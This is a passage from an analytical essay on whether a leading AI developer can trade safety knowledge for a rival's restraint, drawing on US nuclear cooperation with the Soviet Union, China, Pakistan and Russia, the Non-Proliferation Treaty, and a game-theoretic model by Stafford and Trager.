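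Withholding American locks did not permanently keep weapons disassembled. In 2011, Pakistan tested a short-range missile for use on the battlefield, where troops would have little time to assemble a weapon. Hecker describes China as moving from a small, relatively simple arsenal to a large one that is more ready for use. Both countries had military reasons for these changes, and neither had received American locks. Their behaviour suggests that refusing to share locks gives the more capable country little control over how the other deploys its weapons. It doesn't show what a country without any locks would do, because both may have had locks from another source.

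### How far the four cases support Ding

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but other explanations fit most of them too.

| Case | Technology at stake | Contact between engineers | Political relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple coded switch | Very little | Hostile | Concept shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern PALs and warhead safety | Many visits, soon restricted | Mixed, then poor | Help with nuclear materials, no PALs |
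| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Little | Allied against terrorism but distrustful | Basic equipment and training, no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and monitoring | Extensive since 1988 | Unusually good at first | Joint development |

The Soviet case is the strongest argument against a purely political explanation, because the United States shared the concept with its main enemy. It supports Ding's claim about simple devices. His claim about complex devices depends on the contrast between Russia and the other two recipients. A political explanation accounts for that contrast about as well as his does, because relations with Russia were better for most of the period and Washington had an urgent reason to help.

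The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also explain part of the pattern. It forbids helping countries that had not tested a weapon before 1967 to acquire one, which makes giving Pakistan a PAL legally awkward. The treaty is a much weaker explanation for the refusal to China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. Officials who cited it in 1982 may have misunderstood the law, or they may have wanted a polite way to refuse.

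Another possibility is that the United States judged that China and Pakistan didn't need locks, because a country that stores its warheads separately has less use for them. But China asked for PALs and Pakistan built its own locks, so both countries must have had doubts about peacetime storage.

A later episode with China, which Ding's four cases don't cover, counts against both the political explanation and Ding's own. By late 2003, relations between Washington and Beijing were good enough for the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, to call them the best since Nixon's visit in 1972. Scientists on both sides knew each other and wanted to resume work. Hecker reports that the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", because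 the Cox report had persuaded too many people that only China had gained. The Americans never sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme.

The general's demand was partly personal. Hecker was told that the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because even some of their friends and relatives believed the scientists had stolen their best ideas. So engineers who know each other and governments on good terms may still be unable to cooperate if doing so would cause either side trouble at home.

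The two sides also wanted different things. Washington most wanted to discuss guarding nuclear materials and related tasks, but only about 100 of the roughly 20,000 people at China's weapons academy worked on these. The academy's leaders were more interested in basic science, which they hoped would let them catch up more cheaply. A more capable party that offers only the knowledge it considers safe may not draw the recipient's best people to the meetings.

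In all four of Ding's cases, the United States decided whether to share, so they can't show whether another country would have chosen differently. Russia may have done so. Hecker and his colleagues thought in 1994 that China might already have received Russian help with PALs. If so, the American refusal had withheld very little, and the United States had lost a chance to see how China controlled its weapons. But Hecker found that the contacts between Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, which began in the early 1990s and continue today, dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons. The laboratories' engineers know each other well, but as far as outsiders can tell, they have done little joint work on safety. Such contact seems to make sharing complex safety technology possible without making it likely.

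There is least evidence about what recipients did with the help, because outsiders can count visits and dollars but can seldom inspect warheads or guarded storage sites. Ding's study therefore explains when the United States shared its knowledge much better than it shows how much the help improved safety.

### What else travels with the engineers

Ding acknowledges that the networks that spread safety knowledge can also leak secrets. The Chinese case shows how hard it is to measure the damage. After the Cox report, a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information about American warheads by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no sign yet of any effect on China's deployed weapons. It also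 advised the government to keep scientific contacts, because they could help with safety and with preventing the spread of weapons.

Hecker thinks China gained more lasting knowledge from legal contacts than from any stolen drawing. He believes Chinese scientists were more interested in how the Americans ran a good weapons laboratory than in facts about particular weapons. For example, researchers who had worked in the United States went home knowing how to check a computer simulation against experiments. When nuclear testing stopped, China chose an approach to maintaining its warheads much like the American one. It also set up a graduate school inside its weapons academy, and the school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

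Hecker led one of the laboratories that the Cox report accused, so he has reason to play down the spying and defend the exchanges. But his account of what China learned makes the exchanges look worse, so it is easier to believe. His account also shows a weakness in the usual precautions of forbidding certain subjects and checking every slide, because visitors who spend a year in a good laboratory will learn how it works anyway.

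The Americans also learned from the visits. At Lop Nur, Agnew collected rock samples from the drill holes, with his hosts' permission, for Los Alamos to analyse, because the composition of the ground helps in estimating the size of a distant test. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in June 1990 worked in foreign intelligence or were associated with it. Hecker says the visits gave the United States an unprecedented view of a weapons programme it had known little about. A more capable party that counts only what its visitors might give away will overestimate how much it loses from contact.

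### American and Chinese contact up to 2026

After 1999, the United States and China continued to work together on the civilian side, where there were fewer secrets to protect. In October 2005, American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a joint system for managing nuclear materials. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved the protection of 11 facilities with radioactive materials near the venues. In 2011, the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in 2016.

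Hecker says the Americans can't be sure whether any of this reached China's weapons sites, because they lost direct contact with them. He still believes that security improved greatly at all Chinese nuclear sites because civilian specialists passed on what they had learned. His belief is plausible, but the people best placed to confirm it are in China's weapons programme.

A project to convert small research reactors to safer fuel is better documented. China had supplied the reactors to Ghana, Nigeria and three other countries, and they ran on uranium that terrorists could have used in a bomb. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, 2020) describes how American and Chinese engineers converted them. The United States paid $1.7 million and built a test facility in China, and China paid for the conversions.

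The engineers could not simply swap one fuel for the other, because the reactor would have produced too few neutrons to be useful. For the Nigerian reactor, they redesigned the fuel rods to hold almost ten times as much uranium and cut the proportion of the bomb-usable kind from 90% to 13%. They finished converting the reactor in Ghana in 2017 and the one in Nigeria in 2018. The reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria had still not been converted in June 2020.

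The technology was complex, and the engineers worked together for years while relations between their governments got worse, so the case supports Ding's view of what established contact can achieve. But cooperation was easier here than it would be on a warhead, because the reactors were in other countries, the design was China's own, and neither side had to show the other anything it used in its weapons.

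From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers largely avoided the problem of leaking technology by discussing threats and what a security system should achieve, without designing the system. By then China could build any equipment it thought essential, but it was less clear that it would see the need. When Hecker began raising nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they told him it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits to change their minds. Sharing a way of thinking about a danger can therefore still be useful after the other party has caught up technically.

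The workshops stopped with the pandemic, and little has replaced them. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters was "essentially nonexistent". That month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and two Chinese bodies held a two-day unofficial dialogue at the training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), the dialogue covered the use of AI in nuclear security, the security of new types of reactor, and international rules. NTI says strategic competition has derailed official engagement, and Thorpe, also writing for NTI, says official channels are down.

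RAND concludes from the history of PALs that experts should meet early, because later cooperation on AI may depend on whether they already know each other. The nuclear record supports this, but governments can cut off such contacts much faster than scientists can build them. The first Chinese visits to Los Alamos took place in 1978, but a programme wasn't approved until 1994, and it collapsed five years later. The July 2026 dialogue can pass on concepts and help some specialists stay in touch, but they don't install or repair anything together during two days of presentations.

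## Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader that shares safety knowledge can ask for something in return, and it usually most wants the laggard to stay out of the dangerous part of the race. In a *knowledge-for-restraint bargain*, the leader keeps sharing as long as the laggard stays out.

Stafford and Trager worked out when both sides do better by keeping a bargain that trades knowledge for restraint. Their paper is a 2022 draft marked preliminary, and its page at the Centre for the Governance of AI lists no journal version. The basic version of their model assumes that each side sees everything the other does. That makes the bargain easier to keep, so one that fails even then has little chance between parties that can't see what the other does.

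### A race with an unknown finish

Two states accumulate AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and, as described earlier, a failure with probability φ. A failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ.

One of the discoveries will be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power outright, but nobody knows which one. Each time a state goes beyond what anyone knew before, there is a probability θ that it has found transformative AI and won. The winner then receives τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ. If nobody has won yet, the state that is ahead can share as many of its discoveries as it likes.

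In this model, ordinary discoveries also produce payoffs. A discovery that both states know gives each of them α/2 per period, and one that only the leader knows gives the leader α. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has five discoveries, and the laggard has three of the same five. The laggard gets 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 per period, and the leader gets 1.35 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15. If the leader shares one more discovery, it transfers 0.45 per period of its own payoff to the laggard.

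If neither state reacts to what the other did in the past, they race. The race lasts until one of them wins or, if ordinary discoveries earn too little, until one falls so far behind that it gives up.

### The deal and its punishment

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so its lead never changes. The leader shares nothing in the period when it finds transformative AI.

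A *grim trigger* enforces these terms. If the laggard does any research, or the leader doesn't share a discovery, both states race and never return to the deal. The threat is believable because a state whose rival is racing does best by racing too.

The leader becomes certain that it will win, and the laggard gets a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader experiments and the laggard adopts only what the leader has already tried.

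Real research doesn't come in equal units, so the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a fair share. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### Why the gap has to be right

In the paper's main example, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery (ν), and one new discovery in ten is transformative AI (θ). A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to find it. A period of research does 0.25 of damage to each side on average (λφ). An ordinary discovery earns 0.9 (α), winning brings 1 per period (τ), and losing takes away 4 per period (κ). Both states value a payoff 5% less per period of delay (δ = 0.95).

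With these values, the model gives the following totals, measured in periods of research spending. The leader's total is for when the leader has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | Laggard defects |
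| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Leader defects |

A laggard that is one discovery behind races, because it has about one chance in three of winning, and winning would spare it a loss of 4 per period forever. A laggard that is two discoveries behind has only about one chance in four. The deal gives it an average of 0.36 discoveries per period for free, almost as many as the 0.4 it would make itself, so it keeps the deal.

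Withholding one discovery earns the leader an extra 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. But it also starts a race in which the laggard makes its own discoveries, causes accidents and may win. At a gap of 2, avoiding the race is worth slightly more than 8.55 to the leader, so it shares. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard is less of a threat, so the leader withholds.

Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead risks the least by sharing, but it also has the least to fear from a laggard that goes back to racing.

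### Higher stakes can help, up to a point

Now suppose that losing the race takes away only 1 per period instead of 4. The laggard then has less reason to race, so it would keep the deal even at a gap of 1. But the leader also has less to fear from losing, so it defects at every gap. At a gap of 1, it would be 1.2 worse off if it kept the deal.

Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible by frightening a leader that would otherwise have felt safe enough to stop sharing. But they also make the laggard more eager to race, so the gap at which both sides cooperate gets larger. If everything else stays the same, the deal works only at a gap of 1 when losing takes away 2 per period, only at a gap of 2 when it takes away 4, and only at a gap of 3 when it takes away 6. When losing takes away 2.5, the deal doesn't work at any gap, because the laggard defects at a gap of 1 and the leader defects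 at every larger gap.

Rivals may therefore fail to bargain even when the stakes are high. Much depends on the size of the gap between them, and real rivals would have to guess both the gap and the stakes. The exact figures also depend on counting knowledge in whole discoveries. Stafford and Trager think that if knowledge grew smoothly, the laggard might always refuse a deal when the gap was close to zero. They established the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly by numerical calculation, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular number.

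### When the laggard is hopelessly far behind

Unlike in the example, a very large gap can also prevent a race if ordinary discoveries earn too little. A laggard with almost no chance of winning does research only for the income from these discoveries. With the example's values, a period of research would bring it discoveries worth 3.8α on average, while its spending and the damage from its own failures would total 1.25. If α is below about 0.33, the laggard drops out even if the leader shares nothing.

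If α is higher than that, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader can then no longer gain much by making its victory more certain, but it still wants to avoid the laggard's accidents. By withholding a discovery, it keeps an extra α/2 per period. By starting a race, it suffers λφ per period in accidents. It therefore shares with a very distant laggard only if

λφ ≥ α/2.

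In the example, the laggard's research does λφ = 0.25 of damage per period, so the leader shares if α is at most 0.5. But α is 0.9, so a distant laggard races, and only a moderate gap can prevent this. If the damage were 0.45 per period, the leader would share at any gap. A leader that is badly exposed to its rival's accidents is therefore a more reliable partner than one that cares only about winning.

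The basic model allows only one-for-one sharing, which may make deals between parties that are far apart look harder than they are. Suppose each shared item were worth four-fifths as much as an ordinary discovery, both to the laggard that received it and to the leader that gave up its monopoly. With the original values, both sides would then keep the deal even when the gap between them was very large. A laggard with almost no chance of winning should be willing to accept less.

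### Why money is a weaker offer

A leader that keeps its knowledge to itself cannot reliably pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, because the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap between them grows.

Suppose a laggard would give up for good once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader could then stop compensating it without starting a race. At a gap of nine, the laggard knows that the compensation will end with the leader's next discovery, which is 2.5 periods away on average if research succeeds 40% of the time, so it may do better to race. The leader foresees this and stops compensating it at a gap of eight, which the laggard also foresees. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start.

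Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because each shared discovery keeps the laggard close to the leader. If the leader stops sharing next year, the laggard can race from the same distance as today. This threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing, but the leader also has to keep its rival dangerous for the deal to last.

Payments still work in some cases. If research succeeded only 2% of the time, the laggard at a gap of nine could expect payments for another 50 periods and might be content to wait. Stafford and Trager found cases where only payments work, others where only knowledge works, and others where both do. Knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

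Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the leader's technology without learning how it works. This reveals less than sharing the design, but it probably has the same weakness as money. A laggard that only uses the leader's system falls further behind as the leader advances, so its threat to resume racing becomes less credible.

### What kind of knowledge can buy restraint

The main difficulty is that the laggard will give up the race only in exchange for knowledge it values, and such knowledge usually makes it more capable. Pure safety advice may secure very little restraint, because a developer that has agreed not to train the most powerful models has no use for advice on how to train them safely. It might value methods that make its permitted systems more useful and reliable, but those methods have the most *capability leakage*.

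In the example, a cautious leader has little room to offer less valuable knowledge. At a gap of 2, the knowledge that the laggard receives is worth about 35 to it in total, but it prefers the deal to racing by only 2.2. If the shared discoveries were worth 7% less to it than its own, and nothing else changed, it would race. At a gap of 3, it would still accept the deal if they were worth about 16% less, and at a very large gap, almost 30% less. So the closest rival, whose restraint matters most, is the hardest to satisfy with knowledge that the leader considers safe.

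Sharing doesn't necessarily make the laggard more capable than it would otherwise have been. In the example, the laggard would have learned slightly more by racing. The deal is worse for the leader if the laggard would have run out of money or dropped out, because sharing then leads to progress that would not have happened.

The model also leaves out some of the danger. In it, each new discovery has the same chance of being transformative AI, so a laggard with fifty discoveries is no closer to it than one with five. If transformative AI instead requires a certain level of knowledge, each shared discovery brings the laggard closer. A deal that collapses after twenty years could then leave the leader facing a rival that needs only months to finish, when that rival might have needed years if it had dropped out at the start.

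Economists have studied related trade-offs outside AI. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model the direct and indirect effects of a developed country transferring dual-use technology to a developing one when both can also arm. Jansen (2026), in *Share to Scare*, considers firms that can't protect their technology by law. When a firm shares its technology, its competitor imitates it and becomes tougher, but also learns that the firm is tougher than expected. In equilibrium, at most one firm shares, and the incentive to share is strongest for technologies of intermediate efficiency. A leader might therefore discourage a laggard slightly just by showing what it can give away, but this effect is much weaker than a promise of restraint.

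A discovery that the leader has tested can still fail when the laggard uses it. A reactor design that works with experienced operators can fail with inexperienced ones, and an AI method may behave differently in someone else's training system. This makes another weak point of the assumption that shared knowledge brings the recipient no risk of failure because the leader's testing lets the laggard avoid every mistake the leader made.

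The deal between the two states is quite sensitive to the risk from the laggard's first use of a shared discovery. In the example, a period of research does 0.25 of damage and yields 0.4 discoveries, so each new discovery comes with about 0.6 of damage. If the laggard's first use carried just over a quarter of that risk, the leader would stop sharing at a gap of 2, the only gap at which the deal had worked. Teaching the laggard to use each discovery safely would help, so safety knowledge is useful in the deal even if it can't secure restraint on its own.

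The laggard must also be unable to get the knowledge elsewhere. If knowledge spreads as freely as Gan inferred, the leader has much less to offer than in the model. Stafford and Trager propose an international institution that would share knowledge in return for restraint, backed by sanctions like those that limit the spread of nuclear technology. Such controls would also preserve the value of what the leader offers, a use for secrecy that doesn't arise when the leader gives the knowledge away.

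### How peaceful nuclear help got into the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest real example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that had none. Many of those states objected because the treaty would permanently allow only some countries to have the bomb. In 1958, American intelligence had estimated that several of the objectors could build nuclear weapons within a decade.

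The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Two of its articles addressed some of the objections. Article III requires inspections, which must not hamper economic or technological development. In Article IV, the parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

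Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. Several states were close enough to the bomb to make the superpowers offer something, and most of the others were far enough away to accept it. This reading fits the negotiations fairly well, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967, so it had little reason to give up the bomb for help with reactors.

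According to Stafford and Trager, the political scientist Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade. He argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But Swango also recorded that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies refused to join such an unequal system without getting something in return. These states may well have demanded a bargain that the United States didn't feel bound to honour. In the model, a leader that helps states outside the deal removes their reason to join it.

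Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in *Supply to Deny* (2020), which Stafford and Trager cite, that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers tightened their conditions and began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. She concluded that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join.

The treaty differs greatly from the model because the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made their offer. In the model, the leader shares knowledge until it reaches transformative AI, which ends the game. The nuclear powers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, not to get it first. The treaty is therefore better evidence that states will accept knowledge in return for restraint than that such a bargain can hold while both sides are still racing to build the same technology.

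### Whether the help spread the bomb

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, which Stafford and Trager attribute partly to the treaty. But help with peaceful nuclear technology could also have made weapons easier to build. Researchers who tried to measure this effect got conflicting results.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Twelve of them received *sensitive* assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could produce such material. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. When he compared recipients only with similar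 countries that had received no such help, the increase was more than 1,200%.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because only three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired weapons in that period. The effect remained statistically significant when Kroenig left out any one of them, but not when he left out two. None of the three received its help under the treaty's bargain. The Soviet Union began helping China in 1958 and France began helping Israel in 1959, before the treaty existed, and Pakistan never joined.

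Kroenig also checked whether help with building ordinary research or power reactors had the same effect. Countries that received it were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. He suggests that the treaty's bargain may be working. He also found that treaty members were less likely to acquire weapons.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ordinary help. He found that training nuclear scientists or providing reactors makes the recipient more likely both to pursue nuclear weapons and to eventually acquire them, and that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". However, Stafford and Trager report that he also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

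*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined technical cooperation through the IAEA. Stafford and Trager cite it, along with Kroenig and Fuhrmann, as evidence that civilian assistance makes states more likely to pursue and ultimately acquire weapons. Kroenig doesn't really belong in that list, because his main result concerns sensitive assistance and his result for reactors is in the opposite direction. He and others also responded to Fuhrmann's article in the journal that published it (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010).

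One reason for the conflict is that these studies measure the effect of help, which suppliers often gave without asking for restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly had strategic motives, such as strengthening relations with a friendly country, and he found very little evidence that concern about nonproliferation guided them. Help given to win a friend may well spread weapons technology, but its effects are weak evidence about help that stops if the recipient starts a weapons programme.

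The evidence could also mislead because the states that received help or joined the treaty may have differed from the others to begin with. A government that secretly wants the bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, which would make reactors look more dangerous than they are. A government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Some of the restraint may also have come from military protection rather than shared knowledge, since in most versions of Kroenig's analysis, states that had a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire weapons.

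Together, the studies leave little doubt that help with producing weapons-grade material is dangerous. They do not settle whether help with reactors does more harm than good. The evidence that the offer persuaded states to join the treaty is stronger than the evidence that it kept them from wanting weapons afterwards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the treaty, sought weapons anyway and received sensitive help from abroad. A bargain with one group of leading states is weaker if a recipient can get the forbidden knowledge from someone else, as three of these four did from Pakistan.

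### A dividing line and inspectors to watch it

Nuclear suppliers have partly solved the problem of sharing useful knowledge without sharing too much. They sell reactors fairly widely but seldom sell the means to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used fuel, the two steps that can produce material for a bomb. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* counts only 15 states that operate plants for either step. Even the enrichment plants in the United States and France use imported centrifuges that their operators may run but not examine.

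The two kinds of technology overlap, since reactors also produce plutonium, and secrecy has not fully kept them separate. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all built centrifuges from designs stolen from the same European company. But the two can still be distinguished, and a state that keeps to the permitted kind still gets electricity. AI has no obvious equivalent to this distinction. RLHF made chatbots useful and can also improve much more powerful models, so an agreement that allowed it for chatbots but forbade it for those models would be hard to write and even harder to enforce.

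The treaty also has inspectors. The bargain in Stafford and Trager's basic model effectively has them too, because both sides see everything. IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material in a country against its records, but their measurements are never perfect. If a plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1%, they might miss 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Acton compares the inspections to a burglar alarm, because they can't physically stop a state from building a weapon but may expose the attempt early enough to deter it.

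A government that considers breaking the treaty has to reckon with inspectors, but a less capable party that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would face none today. The treaty's record is a test of whether sharing knowledge can secure restraint, but not of whether the same trade would hold without verification.

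## Keeping the trade going when cheating cannot be seen

Stafford and Trager extended their model in two ways to find out whether a bargain that trades knowledge for restraint can survive hidden cheating. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. In the other, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. They found parameter values at which the bargain survives in each case, but they found them by numerical calculation, and they never tried a version that combined the two conditions.

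### A laggard that researches in secret

A cheating laggard keeps collecting the leader's knowledge while its own researchers work in secret. It may reach transformative AI first if their research goes well, and the shared knowledge keeps it from falling further behind than it was when the deal began even if the research goes badly. It can't benefit from its secret discoveries yet, because using them widely would reveal them. The leader learns of the cheating only if a secret experiment causes a failure, at which point the leader ends the deal.

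In an invented example, the laggard values winning at 100, spends 1 on each period of secret research, and loses 25 if there is a failure, counting both the damage and the loss of the deal. If a period of secret research has a 4% chance of winning, the laggard gains by cheating only if the chance of a failure is below 12%. That limit falls to 4% if the chance of winning is 2%. If the chance of winning is 0.8%, the laggard loses by cheating even if there is no chance of a failure.

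In Stafford and Trager's calculations, too, the deal can hold when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when failures are very likely or damaging. Under other conditions the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. For some parameter values, the laggard would stay honest even if nobody could catch it cheating, because it gets the leader's ordinary discoveries anyway and saves the expense of its own research.

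In this version, the leader can detect secret research only when it causes a failure. If failures are rare but severe, the leader will probably not find out until one has done great damage. In the earlier example, a period of research did 0.25 of damage on average. That could mean a 10% chance per period of a failure that does 2.5 of damage, or a 1% chance of one that does 25. A laggard that researched secretly for 25 periods would have a 7% chance of staying hidden in the first case and a 78% chance in the second.

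The model also assumes that the leader notices every failure and that secret tests are as dangerous as open ones. Both assumptions favour the leader. Stafford and Trager concede that a secret programme would probably test on a smaller scale, which should make failures less likely. They don't expect this to change the general pattern, but the leader could rely on being warned in fewer cases. A laboratory could also cover up an accident that harmed nobody outside it.

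Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating might even help. A close laggard that would otherwise refuse the deal might accept it if it could do some research on the side, and the leader might tolerate a programme too small to let the laggard overtake it. This is a remark about the model, not a result derived from it. The leader would also have to know that the cheating is small, which is difficult when it can't see the cheating.

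### A leader that hides its discoveries

If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, it can't insist on receiving one each time the leader makes one. Stafford and Trager therefore use a schedule in which the leader shares one discovery every *K* periods. If the leader misses a date or the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently.

The laggard can check whether the leader shares discoveries on schedule, but the leader can't predict when it will make them. Its lead grows if discoveries come faster than it has to share them and shrinks if they come more slowly. If the lead runs out, the leader will have nothing to share on the next scheduled date. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has nothing left or is withholding something, so a race begins even though nobody has cheated.

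How often this happens depends on *K*. With the values from the earlier example and a gap of two discoveries, an honest leader has the following chance of running out before it finds transformative AI.

| Periods between transfers (*K*) | Discoveries the laggard receives per period | Chance that an honest leader runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1% |

A slow schedule helps the leader keep the deal despite bad luck, but it weakens the deal in two ways. With a transfer every four periods, the laggard gets much less than the 0.4 discoveries per period it could make itself, so it may not want the deal. The gap also grows by 0.15 per period on average, so after about seven periods the laggard would be three discoveries behind, the distance at which the leader in the earlier example preferred to stop sharing.

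Stafford and Trager found that a scheduled deal can work even when the laggard cannot see any of the leader's research, though under narrower conditions than a negotiator would like. It can work if ordinary discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, if their benefits are neither too large nor too small, and if any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI.

Ending the deal forever after one missed transfer seems wasteful when bad luck could explain it. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in cartels whose firms couldn't see how much the others produced. A fall in the price could mean that someone had cheated or only that demand was weak. In their model, the firms respond to a large fall with a price war of limited length. They know that nobody has cheated, but somebody would without the threat of a price war. A leader and a laggard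 could likewise suspend their deal for a fixed time. But firms can carry on as before after a price war, while even a short race could produce an accident or a winner.

Neither extension covers the situation of most rival AI developers, where each side can see little of what the other is doing. A leader that wanted to stop sharing could then claim to suspect secret research, and an honest laggard would have no good way to rebut the claim. The two extensions make it more plausible that such a bargain could work, but they don't show that it does.

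### Trust as a belief

If neither side can see what the other does, each has to rely on what it believes the other wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in Wheeler (2008), defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate with you than exploit your cooperation. Trust can grow out of long acquaintance, as it did between American and Russian weapons scientists, but competing AI developers have seldom worked together in that way.

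Suppose two parties can each cooperate or hold back, which could mean withholding a promised discovery or keeping a forbidden research team. A trustworthy party gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone holds back, 1 if both hold back, and 0 if only the other holds back. An untrustworthy party has the same payoffs, except that it gets 4 if it alone holds back. It therefore always holds back in a single exchange.

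Let *t* be the chance that the other side is trustworthy, and assume a trustworthy side would cooperate. On average, cooperating is worth 3*t* and holding back is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so cooperating is better if *t* is above one half.

Two trustworthy parties that each put the chance at 40% will both hold back and get 1 each instead of 3. Each will then take the other's behaviour as a sign that it was right to be suspicious. The threshold also rises with the harm from being exploited. If being exploited were worth −8 instead of 0, a party would need to be 90% sure of its partner, so sharing a dangerous technology requires much more trust than ordinary trade.

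Wheeler thinks the philosopher Martin Hollis had a powerful objection to this explanation of trust. Hollis argued that purely self-interested parties can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, so real trust requires people who will sometimes act against their own advantage. Kydd's trustworthy party gives up nothing by cooperating, because it prefers 3 to 2. The distinction hardly matters to a leader that only wants to predict the laggard's next move, but it matters more over a long deal. A laggard that cooperates because doing so currently suits it may stop when it gets close to transformative AI, while a party that is trustworthy in Hollis's sense might not.

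Kydd also found, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), that trustworthy parties can raise each other's trust through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a model of Kydd's in the laboratory and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The result is encouraging, but laboratory participants have much less to lose than a government.

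### Starting small

The parties can take a small risk by starting with a small exchange. Suppose they first make an exchange with payoffs a tenth as large, and then the full one. Assume for now that an untrustworthy party reveals itself by holding back in the small exchange, and that any holding back ends cooperation, so each side gets a payoff of 1 in the full exchange.

A trustworthy party that cooperates in the small exchange gets 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 in total from a trustworthy partner and 0 + 1 = 1 from an untrustworthy one. If it holds back at the start, it gets 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 or 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. It should cooperate if

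3.3*t* + (1 − *t*) > 1.2*t* + 1.1(1 − *t*),

which is true when *t* is above 1/22, or about 4.5%. (If the small exchange is a tenth of the full deal and not an addition to it, the threshold is 5%.) The threshold drops so far because cooperating with a cheat loses only 0.1, while refusing to cooperate with an honest partner loses 2.1.

The economist Joel Watson developed a formal theory of starting small in two papers from 1999 and 2002. In his models, two partners who are unsure of each other raise the stakes over time. Trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are at first, if the stakes start small enough. For safety knowledge, the natural first steps are warnings and agreed reporting procedures. Training methods that improve products would come much later, if at all.

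The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar for the Cold War in 1962, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory act, then carries it out on schedule. It invites the other side to respond but goes ahead even without a response. If the other side does something comparable, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side pushes back just enough to restore the earlier position. The first side keeps its main defences throughout.

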